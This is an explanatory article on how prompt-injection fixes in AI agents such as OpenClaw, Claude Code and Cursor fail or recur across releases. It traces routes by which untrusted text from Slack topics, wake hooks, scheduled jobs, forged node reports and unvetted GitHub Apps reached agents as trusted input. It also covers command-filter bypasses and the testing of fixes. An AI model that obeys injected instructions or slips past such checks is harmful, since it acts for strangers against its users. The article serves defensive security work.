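# Verifying that fixes for prompt-handling flaws in AI agents hold across releases

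## What a prompt-handling fix is and how it can stop working

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. Before each choice, the software gives the model a single text that combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails, web pages, files or earlier results the task has brought in. The code that combines them is called context assembly. Some of this material comes from people who have no right to direct the agent, but the model sometimes treats it as instructions and follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

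A prompt-handling fix is a change meant to stop a known case of prompt injection. Projects usually announce such fixes with a version number, and users who install that version reasonably assume the problem is gone. But the problem can return in later releases, because the fix depends on code, models and settings that people keep changing.

### From an email to an action

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mail and send messages on the user's behalf. The user asks it to summarise a benign email from a caterer. The email confirms a menu and asks the reader to tell the whole team that lunch has moved to noon.

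*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The software first gives the model the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's request. The model produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its parameters. Here the call asks for the caterer's email. The software runs the call, adds the email to the context and gives the longer text back to the model. The model should then write a summary, but it could instead produce another tool call, this time to message the team about lunch. That call looks the same whether the user or the caterer prompted it, and the software will send the message unless something else checks the call.

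Conventional programs take different kinds of input through separate interfaces. An agent puts all its input into one context, with markers between the parts, and Wang and colleagues attribute prompt injection to this lack of separation. Because the model processes the context as one sequence, it can treat untrusted text as trusted. Developers can give each piece of text a trust label, which records whether its source may give instructions. But once the software prints that label into the prompt, the model processes it as more text and may give it too little weight.

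Deleting every sentence that looks like an instruction would not solve the problem either, because the user probably wants to know that lunch has moved. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Many defences did well on existing benchmarks by suppressing the incoming content, which helps little when the task depends on that content.

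### Where a fix can sit

Wang and colleagues sort 41 published defences into 18 that work on text, seven that work on the model and 16 that work on the agent's actions. Dividing the text group again helps in tracking a fix over time, because code that cleans or labels text fails for different reasons from a filter that judges it. *PVDetector* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, also separates input processing from detection in its survey of defences. A fix can therefore be in the code that assembles the prompt, a filter, the model's training or the limits on what the agent may do.

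In the code that assembles the prompt, a developer can remove risky text or label it. For the email assistant, this might mean stripping invisible characters from subject lines and marking the body as outside content. The maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, have used both methods. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) records a fix that stripped control characters from a folder path before it entered the prompt, and CIRCL's *GHSA-7G8C-CFR3-VQQR* (2026) records one that marked certain externally triggered events as untrusted. Such a fix lasts only while all the relevant text passes through the repaired code. A programmer who reorganises the code may move the cleaning step so that it runs after the text has been joined into the prompt. Someone who adds support for calendar invitations may write a new function that never calls the repaired one.

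A filter, or detector, checks whether text looks like an injection. Many filters are language models or smaller classifiers. A team can reintroduce an old flaw by switching to a cheaper filter, raising the score needed to block text, or exempting one source to save time. A filter can also become less effective when the defenders change nothing, because attackers change their wording. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 used automated search to find text that works, while developers of defences still tested mainly against hand-written templates.

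The company that makes the model can train it to disregard instructions in outside text, but the agent project often has no control over this. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists "instability under change" as a separate risk: model providers release new versions with different failure modes, and a product's behaviour can change even though nobody has edited its code. A project may also switch models to save money. If the old model summarised an email without following the instructions in it, that email needs testing again on the new model.

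Limits on actions restrict what the agent can do after reading a text, without changing the text itself. The email assistant might lose permission to send anything while it handles outside mail, or it might have to ask the user first. Such a limit can hold even when the model has followed text it should have ignored. One low-severity OpenClaw advisory, as GitLab reproduces it, describes a wrong trust label that could strengthen an injection but did not directly bypass the agent's tool policy or its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs commands.

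However, each limit applies to particular tools and modes, and agents keep gaining more of both. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. In 127, extensions could widen the agent's authority. In 123, an action the software checks in interactive use might be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic one. These situations need review, but the researchers did not confirm them as vulnerabilities. Developers also have reason to loosen limits. In tests by Wang and colleagues, some defences at this level cost up to three times the baseline, and others refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks.

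### Five outcomes that people call "the bug came back"

Suppose the developers fix the lunch problem, but some releases later a user reports that the assistant has sent an unrequested message again. There are five possible explanations.

| Outcome | What happened in the email assistant | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fix | The fix strips one kind of invisible character and leaves a related kind | A close variant of the reported case still works on the first fixed release |
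| Missed parallel path | The software labels emails, but calendar invitations reach the model without a label | The second route existed when the fix came out and never ran the repaired code |
| Bypass | The filter runs as designed, and a newly worded email gets past it | Logs show that the unchanged filter examined the email and let it through |
| Regression | A rewrite of the mail code drops the label | The same test fails before the fix, passes after it and fails again later, and a change in between removed or weakened the fix |
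| New flaw | The fix adds a list of trusted senders, and outsiders can add themselves to it | The faulty code first appears in the fix itself, or in a new feature |

A missed parallel path is a kind of incomplete fix, but it has a separate row because the repair is different. Developers have to find every route or send all of them through one shared check. OpenClaw has 15 adapters for messaging platforms, and according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), each implements its own sender authorisation. After correcting one adapter, developers still have to inspect the other 14. Dai and colleagues found several routes to similar authority in 152 of their 157 projects.

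The line between an incomplete fix and a bypass is less clear. If developers set out to remove all control characters and overlooked some, the fix was incomplete. If a classifier known to be fallible misses a new phrasing, "bypass" is the better word. The distinction affects whether a failure gets its own CVE number, the industry's standard identifier for a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" should not ordinarily count as a vulnerability, so some filter bypasses may never receive a number. For an incomplete fix, the numbering authority may issue a new number or reuse the old one. The number of CVE entries is therefore a poor measure of how often fixes fail.

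Calling a flaw a regression requires the most specific evidence. Older guidance from the CVE Program (2014) described a case in which a flaw appears in version 3.1, the developers fix it in 3.2, and exactly the same flaw reappears in 3.4. The guidance called for a new CVE number because users would have associated the old one with version 3.1 and its patch. It did not treat a flaw as a regression if someone later discovered that other versions were also affected, with no fix in between.

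Outsiders therefore need the code history as well as the advisory, and they cannot always get it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 OpenClaw advisories and used a public vulnerability database to try to match each one to the code change that fixed it, but could not match 130 of them. Without that code change, it is hard to tell whether a later failure happened because the fix was removed or because it was bypassed.

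### Regression tests and oracles

A regression test reruns a known case after every change and fails if the flaw returns. It needs an oracle, the rule for deciding whether a run passed. How exact the oracle can be depends on whether the test includes the model.

A developer can feed a saved email to the context assembly code and inspect the resulting text without running the model. If the developer also keeps details such as the date constant, the same email produces the same text every time, so the test can simply compare the output with the expected text. The email body must appear inside its marker, after the system prompt, with the invisible characters removed. Dai and colleagues describe such tests in an open-source project called oh-my-claudecode. The tests check that a fixed system header comes first, that system, file and user text stay in order, and that the code rejects file paths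 containing line breaks. If a later edit drops the header, the header test fails the next time it runs.

Tests that run the real model are nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued". Many different summaries of the caterer's email would be acceptable, so a test can't compare the output with a single expected answer. A test may also pass once and fail the next time even though nobody has changed the system.

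It helps to check the assistant's action instead of its wording, since it either called the sending tool or did not. But if the assistant sends the unwanted message in one run out of 20, a single test will miss the fault 95% of the time, so judging whether a fix works takes repeated runs and some statistics.

An exact test of the assembled text can show that the label is present, but not that the model respects it, and it covers only the routes that the developer thought to include. The developer can also test limits on actions exactly, by replacing the model with a script that always requests the forbidden message and checking that the software refuses. The developer still has to estimate how well the model resists.

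Few open-source projects seem to test for prompt injection. Dai and colleagues found conventional tests in 137 of the 157 projects they studied (87.3%) and tests aimed at security or safety in 95. Only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar adversarial input. All 157 are public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, so the figures don't cover companies' private testing.

### How to read an advisory

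An advisory is a public notice of a vulnerability. It usually has a CVE number, a GHSA number (GitHub's own identifier) or both, and it lists the affected and patched versions. An affected range with no lower bound, such as "< 2.0.2", includes every version before 2.0.2, according to GitHub's *Best practices for writing repository security advisories*.

Because of this default, a reader cannot tell from a version range whether anyone tested the early versions. OSV, an open vulnerability database, stores the starting point of such a range as "0". The developers of the Go programming language define that value to mean that the flaw has existed from the "beginning of time". OSV's own pages display the same value as "Unknown introduced version / All previous versions are affected".

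A lower bound is more informative, but it doesn't always show when a flaw was introduced. OSV's *CVE-2026-43566* (2026) lists OpenClaw 2026.4.7 as the first affected version and 2026.4.14 as the fixed one. The flaw may have arrived in 2026.4.7, either with a new feature or through a change that broke an earlier protection. In other advisories, the lower bound only marks the start of a separate release branch. GitHub gives the example of a flaw in the data store etcd that existed in two branches, with the affected ranges "< 3.3.23" and ">= 3.4.0-rc.0, <= 3.4.9".

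A lower bound can also appear after a backport, when maintainers carry a fix to an older branch. A contributor to the GitHub discussion *Improve security advisory form* described a flaw listed as "< 2.0.2". After the maintainers also fixed the older branch in version 1.1.1, the affected versions formed two ranges, one below 1.1.1 and one from 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.0.2. The second range started at 2.0.0 even though the flaw was older. To argue for a regression, a reader should look for an earlier advisory about the same behaviour, with a patched version below the new lower bound, and then for the code change that undid the fix.

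Databases can also differ on the upper end of the affected range. In OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f*, another OpenClaw advisory, the affected versions run up to 2026.4.2 and the patched version is 2026.4.8. For the same flaw, GitLab (2026) lists all versions before 2026.4.8 as affected. OpenClaw released version 2026.4.7, which is affected according to GitLab but is outside the range in OSV's text.

The patched range needs the most caution. CIRCL's *GHSA-G2HM-779G-VM32* (2026), a copy of GitHub's notice for CVE-2026-43566, lists the patched versions as ">= 2026.4.14", with no upper limit. The maintainers published that notice in April 2026, so the range includes releases they had not yet written or tested. It will keep including them until someone finds the flaw again and corrects the notice or publishes a new one.

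## OpenClaw: one trust rule repaired in release after release

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and direct through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. It can read files, control a web browser, run commands and send messages. It came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and became OpenClaw on 29 January, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, a study from Texas A&M University. In mid-February its developer, Peter Steinberger, announced that he was moving to OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* reported that the project was becoming a foundation with financial and technical support from OpenAI.

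The project grew quickly. Around the time of Steinberger's move, it had 200,000 stars on GitHub and 3,400 proposed code changes waiting for a decision, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. Fort's company had found 15 flaws in the code with an automated system. New versions also come out often. OSV lists ten tagged versions from 2026.4.7 to 2026.4.12, including three betas. At that pace, a fix can be several releases old within two weeks.

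OpenClaw's maintainers have published hundreds of advisories, including a series about the rule that untrusted text must not reach the model as trusted text. Read in version order, these advisories give an unusually full public history of one kind of repair.

### Slack topics, other sessions and folder names

The first flaw affected users who connected OpenClaw to Slack. The context assembly code could copy a channel's topic and description into the system prompt, and other members of the workspace can often edit those fields. *CVE-2026-24764*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives 2026.2.2 as the last affected version. The maintainers fixed the flaw in 2026.2.3, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) links to the code change without describing it.

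The Slack flaw was the first in this series, so it is the starting point for judging the others. That judgment depends on how broadly the rule is defined. None of the later advisories contradicts the Slack fix if the developers only meant to keep Slack topics out of the system prompt. But if they meant to keep all outside text out of trusted positions, they had closed only one of many routes.

Untrusted instructions could also pass between the agent's own sessions. OpenClaw can hold several, each with its own history, and an agent in one session can send a message to another. Model providers require a conversation to alternate between user and assistant, so OpenClaw stored such a message as if the user had written it. An outsider who had misled the agent in one session could therefore have passed instructions to another with the user's apparent authority.

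According to the Texas A&M researchers, the fix stores a record of origin with the message, identifying the source as an outside user, another session or the system. When OpenClaw rebuilds the context from a stored conversation, it adds a short note before any message from another session. The code that prepares long-term memory skips those messages, so an agent's instruction isn't later mistaken for the user's. The message keeps the role "user" because a different role would have broken compatibility with the providers. The protection therefore works only where code checks the record of origin, and a new feature that reads old conversations without checking it would bring back the old behaviour.

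Under the definitions used here, this was a missed parallel path, though the fit is loose because the text came from inside OpenClaw and not directly from an outsider. GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026) gives 2026.2.13 as the first fixed version but links to the release page for 2026.2.12, so someone running 2026.2.12 would have to check the code for the fix.

Version 2026.2.13 also closed a prompt injection route through log files. OpenClaw had not been cleaning or shortening the details that a connecting program supplies about itself before logging them. According to GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), this text became a prompt injection risk when someone later used a language model to read the logs, for example while debugging. This path is easy to miss because the code that writes a log has no visible connection to the code that builds a prompt.

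Version 2026.2.15 introduced the fix, mentioned earlier, that strips control characters from the working folder's path because they could disturb the structure of the system prompt. According to OSV, the code that works out the path now applies the same cleaning as an extra safeguard. This makes the fix more durable, because the path is still cleaned if a later edit removes one of the two steps. But a test that checks only the finished prompt won't detect the removal, since it passes as long as either step remains.

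The folder path was a straightforward case of a missed parallel path, because it again let outside text into the system prompt. The notices for sessions, logs and folder names all list every earlier version as affected. This suggests that these routes were already open when the Slack fix came out, but doesn't prove it, because that range may only be the default.

### Events marked "System:"

OpenClaw's Slack handling needed another repair in 2026.4.2, again because of a missed parallel path. OpenClaw's users can set an allowlist, a list of the people whose messages the agent may receive. When somebody on the list replied in a Slack thread, OpenClaw checked who had sent the reply but not who had written the earlier messages it fetched from the thread. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026) describes how text from people outside the list could enter the context as a result.

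The fixes that followed concerned events, which are things that happen outside the conversation, such as a long command finishing. OpenClaw reports them to the model by adding lines that begin with "System:". It can present an event as trusted or untrusted, which matters because some events contain text from other sources.

One source of events is the wake hook, an address where another program can send a message to start the agent working. CVELogic's *OpenClaw* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' notice, describes how a message from a wake hook could enter the prompt as a trusted system event instead of an untrusted one. The sending program had to authenticate first, but authentication establishes which program sent the message, and that program may be forwarding a stranger's text. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.4.8.

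The same release dealt with output from background tasks, which had also appeared in trusted events. OSV's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) mentions an "intended" downgrade that lowers the trust given to command results. Results from commands that finished in the background on the local machine skipped this step. Of all the advisories in the series, this one fits the definition of a missed parallel path most exactly, because the developers meant an existing protection to apply and one route bypassed it. For the wake hook, the notice mentions no existing protection, but the mistake was the same, and a missed parallel path is again the best description.

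Release 2026.4.14 fixed another problem with wake events, this time in a limit on what the agent may do. A heartbeat is a run that the agent starts on a timer, without a new request, and it can have the owner's authority. OpenClaw should withdraw that authority if the run includes untrusted content. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, which reproduces the maintainers' text, the check for untrusted content could skip wake events. The fix makes the check cover wake and hook events, and withdraws the owner's authority when they are untrusted. So from 2026.4.8 to 2026.4.12, a wake message could have the correct label while the run that handled it kept the owner's authority.

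This flaw is most likely a parallel path missed by a new protection, although its lower bound, 2026.4.7, makes it the best candidate for a regression among the prompt-handling cases. The maintainers' title describes events that the downgrade "missed", and VulnCheck, a security company that assigned the CVE number, filed the flaw under CWE-184, the standard category for an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. None of the earlier advisories in the series reports a fix for the same behaviour. The check was probably new or newly rewritten in 2026.4.7 and left out one kind of event from the start, but only the code history could confirm this.

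In release 2026.4.20, the maintainers fixed the trust label on reports from scheduled jobs. An outside program could trigger such a job, which ran separately from the main session and then reported its result there. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026), the report could arrive without the setting "trusted: false", and OpenClaw then showed it to the model as a trusted event. OpenClaw treated events as trusted by default, so programmers had to remember the setting whenever they added a new kind of event, and forgetting it produced no error. If events had been untrusted by default, the same oversight would at worst have made the agent too cautious.

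This flaw looks like one more missed parallel path, with the same symptom as the two flaws fixed in 2026.4.8. VulnCheck's description, in OSV's *CVE-2026-44999*, refers to a failure to "preserve" untrusted labels, which might suggest that a working label was lost. But neither description mentions a release in which the label worked, and the affected range again covers all earlier versions.

The last case in the series concerns nodes, devices or processes that a user pairs with OpenClaw's central gateway so that the agent can run commands on them. A node reports back on each command. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55348* (2026) describes how the gateway accepted these reports without enough evidence that they belonged to a command it had authorised. Someone who already controlled a paired node could forge a report and steer a session towards capabilities that the node should not have provided.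 The maintainers added the missing origin check in release 2026.5.18, and the notice appeared on 2 July.

The April repairs also covered command results, so the May flaw is closest to a missed parallel path. But the April fix lowered the trust given to genuine results, while the May fix concerned whether a result was genuine. A test written for the April fix could have kept passing while the May flaw remained open.

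### Parallel paths and one guard that wore out

None of these advisories reports that a later change removed or reverted an earlier fix. The rule's public history mainly shows parallel paths, which the maintainers closed one at a time.

Some OpenClaw fixes outside prompt handling were incomplete in the ordinary sense. In January the maintainers patched a flaw that let an attacker take over an installation after a single click. The security firms Depthfirst and Snyk soon found the fix incomplete, SecurityWeek reported, and another fix followed in release 2026.1.30. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41384* (2026) has "Incomplete Fix for CVE-2026-4039" in its title. In that flaw, a project's configuration file could set environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. The maintainers completed the repair in 2026.3.24. The title helps anyone tracking fixes because it links the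 flaw to the older one. The notices about "System:" events contain no such link, so a reader has to notice the resemblance.

The nearest thing to a regression is a guard that weakened as the program grew. OpenClaw lets the model change some of its own configuration but blocks changes to sensitive settings. According to GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), the developers maintained the list of blocked settings by hand. The list fell behind as they added settings to the program, and the model could change sensitive ones missing from it. A regression test that tried the settings on the original list would have kept passing. To catch the problem, a test has to check every setting in the current version and fail if it finds one that nobody has classified.

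Larger counts show the same pattern. *X.js* (2026) is a collection of reproducible exploits for packages written for Node.js, the system OpenClaw runs on. *X.js* counts an advisory as a recurrence if it concerns the same package and class of flaw as an earlier advisory and affects a version released after the earlier fix. By that measure, 50 of its 56 OpenClaw advisories are recurrences. Across all packages in 2026, 125 of 278 advisories (45%) are recurrences, and the share is 34% when OpenClaw is excluded.

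The researchers warn that they count repeated classes "without implying that the same bug was reintroduced". They counted a recurrence only if the earlier fix had stopped the earlier exploit, which rules out first fixes that never worked. The recurrences are therefore a mixture of parallel paths, bypasses, new flaws and perhaps regressions. Identifying the regressions would require running each old exploit again on the later releases. The collection's four classes include command injection and path traversal but not prompt injection, so the figures describe how OpenClaw's code fails in general.

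Among AI agents and tools, a group dominated by OpenClaw, the median recurrence came 11 days after the previous advisory of its kind, compared with 2.8 years for other libraries. Gaps of a few days are to be expected when people examine a popular project closely and try similar attacks as soon as they have read about the first. They could also arise if developers using AI tools write new flaws that quickly. *X.js* has no data to distinguish between these explanations.

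*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, a paper from researchers at the University at Buffalo, derives code-search rules from 229 OpenClaw advisories and tests them on 217 more that the researchers collected after finishing the rules. With the code analysis tool CodeQL, the new rules flagged 75.1% of the later flaws, compared with 13.8% for the tool's standard security rules. With another tool, Semgrep, the figures were 66.8% and 21.7%. The new rules' detection rates on the later advisories were within four percentage points of their rates on the original set, so later flaws evidently had much the same form as earlier ones. However, the rules also raise many false alarms on current code, so part of their success comes from flagging code too broadly. They also cover five categories of flaw, of which prompt handling is only one.

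### Why the same decision had to be right in so many places

The Texas A&M researchers counted 470 OpenClaw advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit that ended in mid-February. Another 150 followed before the end of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first group, and the remaining 247 came in March and April.

They classified each advisory by the part of the system at fault. Five of the 190 advisories in a February snapshot concerned the context window, meaning everything the model reads during a session, as did 11 of the April total of 470. The share hardly changed, from 2.6% to 2.3%. The researchers analyzed six cases more closely, including messages between sessions, Slack metadata, log headers, the names of linked resources and parts of file paths. These numbers understate how often the trust rule failed,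 because the researchers counted related faults in other parts of the code under those parts. For instance, when an adapter for a messaging platform accepts the wrong sender, the advisory belongs to the channel group, which grew from 35 advisories in February to 119 in April.

The researchers attribute this to OpenClaw enforcing trust separately at each call site, meaning each place in the code that invokes a given function. The programmer who wrote the Slack adapter decided how far to trust a topic, and the same decision was made separately in the code for wake hooks, scheduled jobs and messages between sessions. The researchers also found that many components were written as if their input came from a cooperative source, which is reasonable in a closed system but wrong in one that reads strangers' messages.

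The advisories on "System:" events fit this account well. Several pieces of code produced events, each had to set the right label, and the maintainers repaired them in separate releases. However, the researchers inferred the cause from OpenClaw's own code and fixes, and did not compare OpenClaw with a similar project that decides trust in one place. A better-designed program under intense scrutiny could also have a long series of advisories, although the same mistake would probably recur less often.

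They recommend requiring every piece of text that enters the context to carry a tag stating its origin, extending the record that OpenClaw introduced for messages between sessions. When the model asks to use a tool, the software would check where the instruction came from before allowing the call. This check is important because a model can ignore a tag that it only reads as text. With central enforcement, developers could focus regression tests on one shared function and then check that no route bypasses it. However, a mistake in that function would affect every route at once.

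Later findings suggest that the problem continued after the spring. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited OpenClaw in 2026 and confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high-severity. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own September report, mentions permissions that did not carry over correctly through multi-step requests and cases in which the software checked one resource and then acted on another. The maintainers made the repairs in 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support version. On 26 September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another missing authorisation check, in the Slack plugin.

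The project has added protections that users must switch on. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, includes a sandbox for untrusted code that is off by default. A test run with the sandbox on would therefore be weak evidence about an ordinary installation.

### Tests that approved the flaw

OpenClaw had automated tests before these advisories, but in at least one case they treated the flawed behavior as correct. Telegram gives every account a permanent numeric ID. Users can also choose a username, and if they change it or give it up, somebody else can take it. OpenClaw's Telegram adapter checked senders against the allowlist by either ID or username. If an owner had approved a friend by username and the friend later gave up that name, whoever took it next could give the agent instructions.

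According to the Texas A&M researchers, the project's test suite included a test that the adapter let group messages through when the sender's username was on the list, and it passed. The fix removed the username comparison, and the developers rewrote the test to match. They retitled it to say that the adapter blocks such messages and requires numeric IDs, and changed the number of times the software should process the message from one to zero.

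The adapter for Nextcloud Talk, another messaging service, had a similar history. It accepted display names, which any user can change. The tests confirmed that matching by name worked, but none checked whether it was safe. The February snapshot contained 13 advisories with this root cause, across adapters for different platforms.

A test suite records the behaviour its writers wanted at the time, so a developer who tightened the check before the Telegram fix would have seen a test fail and might have concluded that the change was a mistake. Anyone who restores matching by username now will see a failure, unless someone has removed the reversed test or changed it back. Someone might change it back, because the old behaviour was convenient and users had relied on it. The developers reduced the pressure to do so by adding a repair command that looks up the usernames in an existing configuration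 and replaces them with numeric IDs.

The Nextcloud Talk fix has a second safeguard. The developers removed "name" from the matching function's permitted results, so any code that still relies on that result will not compile. Unlike a test, this check does not require someone to think of a particular message to try.

Neither safeguard covers every confusion about identity. The NixOS security tracker describes a WhatsApp flaw in which a group's ID could satisfy a list meant for individual senders with elevated rights. It affected versions from 2026.3.22 until the maintainers fixed it in 2026.6.6. The first affected version came after the February repairs, but the flaw involves a different identifier, which suggests that it is new rather than a return of the old one.

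### What "targeted regression tests" establishes

According to both advisories for flaws fixed in 2026.4.8, the maintainers rechecked the fix before publication against "main", the project's central line of development, "including targeted regression tests for the affected security boundary". Both advisories also include the exact commit, or saved state of the code, that the maintainers verified.

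This is more than many projects provide. It commits the maintainers to a claim about one identifiable state of the code, which an outsider can fetch and examine. It also indicates that they had tests for these specific flaws and did not rely on the general suite.

The statement leaves out most of what a later reader would need. It doesn't name the tests or explain whether they ran a real model or only inspected the assembled text. It also doesn't report whether the same tests failed on the version before the fix, and without that result a passing test may be testing the wrong thing. It includes no commitment to rerun the tests on later releases. The maintainers checked the main branch, but most users install a package that the project builds from it.

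The word "targeted" also marks a limit, as 2026.4.8 shows. That release contained both verified fixes, but the owner downgrade still skipped wake events, which wasn't fixed until 2026.4.14, and reports from scheduled jobs were unlabelled until 2026.4.20. The tests may have been good for the paths they covered, but a reader would have been wrong to take "the affected security boundary" to mean the whole boundary between trusted and untrusted events.

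The notice for the owner downgrade has no comparable statement. It lists the code change and the first stable release that includes it, which shows that the fix shipped. To check whether a fix still works, someone has to turn the advisory into a test and run it on the current release, which takes some care.

### Different grades and missing numbers

A team with limited time will probably retest the most serious flaws first, but the published scores are a poor guide to severity. Most advisories carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The table shows the scores and CVE numbers as the databases listed them, mostly between April and July 2026. Some entries use CVSS version 3.1 and others version 4.0, so small differences in score mean little.

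| Flaw | First fixed version | CVE number | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack topic and description | 2026.2.3 | CVE-2026-24764 | 3.7, low |
| Messages between sessions | 2026.2.13 | None listed | 7.1, high |
| Folder path | 2026.2.15 | In the NVD since 20 February | 8.6, high |
| Wake hooks | 2026.4.8 | None listed | 8.5, high |
| Background output | 2026.4.8 | None listed | 7.3, high |
| Owner downgrade | 2026.4.14 | CVE-2026-43566 | 9.1, critical |
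| Scheduled jobs | 2026.4.20 | CVE-2026-44999 | 5.3, medium |
| Node reports | 2026.5.18 | None listed | 7.2, high |

The Slack flaw has a score of 3.7, although its title includes "Remote Code Execution", a phrase that normally signals an emergency. The maintainers describe the scheduled jobs flaw as low severity, but the score beside their description is medium. In the wake hook flaw, the software also presented untrusted text as a trusted event, but the score is 8.5. The two notices came out 16 days apart.

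Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the attacker. The score for the wake hook flaw is based on an attacker with local access and some privileges, and the maintainers add that they regard OpenClaw as a local assistant under its user's control. VulnCheck's record for the owner downgrade, as OSV reproduces it, is based on an attacker who works over a network and needs no privileges. Both flaws involve wake events, so grouping these flaws by the rule they broke would be a better way to choose what to retest than sorting them by score.

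The missing CVE numbers make such grouping harder. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the project's security page listed 255 advisories by 10 March 2026. VulnCheck had identified 170 without a CVE number and asked to handle them as a batch. One OpenClaw maintainer replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE, which coordinates the CVE system, also objected, because the procedure was for claiming individual vulnerabilities, not everything from one supplier. VulnCheck later assigned numbers to some of the flaws, including the owner downgrade and the scheduled jobs.

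*No-CVE advisories*, an undated tracker by an individual researcher, lists 297 advisories, of which 150 have a fix but no CVE number, ten of them critical. Many companies' security scanners work from CVE numbers, Gooding notes, and may not detect a flaw that has only a GHSA number. A researcher who searches the CVE list to check whether a new flaw is a regression will also miss earlier fixes for flaws that never received a CVE number.

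Raw counts of GHSA entries can overstate the number of flaws, since some flaws appear twice. GitLab's *GHSA-7hrg-5w46-5r2x* (2026) records that GitHub's database held two entries for the Slack thread flaw until its reviewers withdrew one. Corgea's *Duplicate Advisory* shows the same for a browser protection that missed some ways of typing into a page. Databases may also file older entries under the project's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot.

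## Claude Code and Cursor: repeated patches in coding agents

OpenClaw's maintainers spent much of 2026 correcting how their program labelled text before it reached the model. The companies behind coding agents have made more of their fixes at a later stage, to the limits on which commands an agent may run, which files it may read and where it may send data. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Cursor, a code editor from Anysphere, both let a model change a software project and run commands in it. Researchers have repeatedly found a new way around these agents' limits soon after a patch.

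### Untrusted text, secrets and commands in one process

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue in a public project to report a bug, or open a pull request to propose an edit. Either can trigger a workflow, a set of jobs that GitHub runs on a temporary machine called a runner. According to Microsoft, the runner may hold the code, GitHub tokens, cloud credentials and keys to other services. Conventional workflows run fixed steps, such as a test suite. When a project adds a coding agent, a model reads the issue and decides what to do on that machine.

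Microsoft recommends that such an agent have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change something or communicate with the outside. This limit is hard to meet. An agent that sorts incoming issues must read strangers' text and write something back, even if only a label. RyotaK (2026) points out in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Anthropic's GitHub integration also needs an Anthropic API key, which is a secret. Developers therefore try to block each way of misusing the secrets, and the protection has to hold for every tool the agent has.

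A command filter is one such protection. Claude Code runs some commands without asking the user because they only read data, so it has to recognise the ones that do more. OSV's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code has Sed Command Validation Bypass that Allows Arbitrary File Writes* (2025) records a November error in how it interpreted sed, a text-editing command. *GHSA-xq4m-mc3c-vvg3* (2025), which Anthropic published on GitHub in December, describes other parsing errors in the same read-only check. Another sed flaw followed in February, in OSV's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Piped sed Command* (2026). It may have bypassed the November fix or been a case the fix had never covered. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that Adversa AI, a security company, found a weakness it called GuardFall in the command filters of 10 of 11 popular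 open-source agents.

### A check that trusted any GitHub App

The Claude Code GitHub Action, an add-on that runs Claude Code inside a workflow, should by default respond only to people with write access to the project. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that the function enforcing this rule accepted any GitHub App (an automated account that software uses to work with projects) without checking its permissions.

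The rule relied on a project's administrators having installed every app that appeared there, but anyone can create an app and use it to open issues in public projects that have never installed it. A stranger could therefore start a run meant for trusted users and try to obtain its credentials through prompt injection. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic used a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could also have altered the action and reached the projects that download it.

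RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. The action has a "tag" mode, which answers when somebody mentions Claude, and an "agent" mode, which carries out a prompt written into the workflow. Tag mode already had a second check that a human had triggered the run. The fix added that check to agent mode, another parallel path that had been missed.

In the code change that RyotaK reproduces, the comment above the new line gives its purpose as preventing "bot-triggered loops", which makes the fix easier to undo by accident. A programmer who later solves the loop problem another way could reasonably delete the line and reopen the flaw. A regression test that sends an event from an unknown app in each mode would catch the deletion.

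On 17 January RyotaK also reported that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues included a setting that let any user trigger the workflow. The documentation described the setting as a "significant security risk", but many projects had copied it from the example. A month later, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent.

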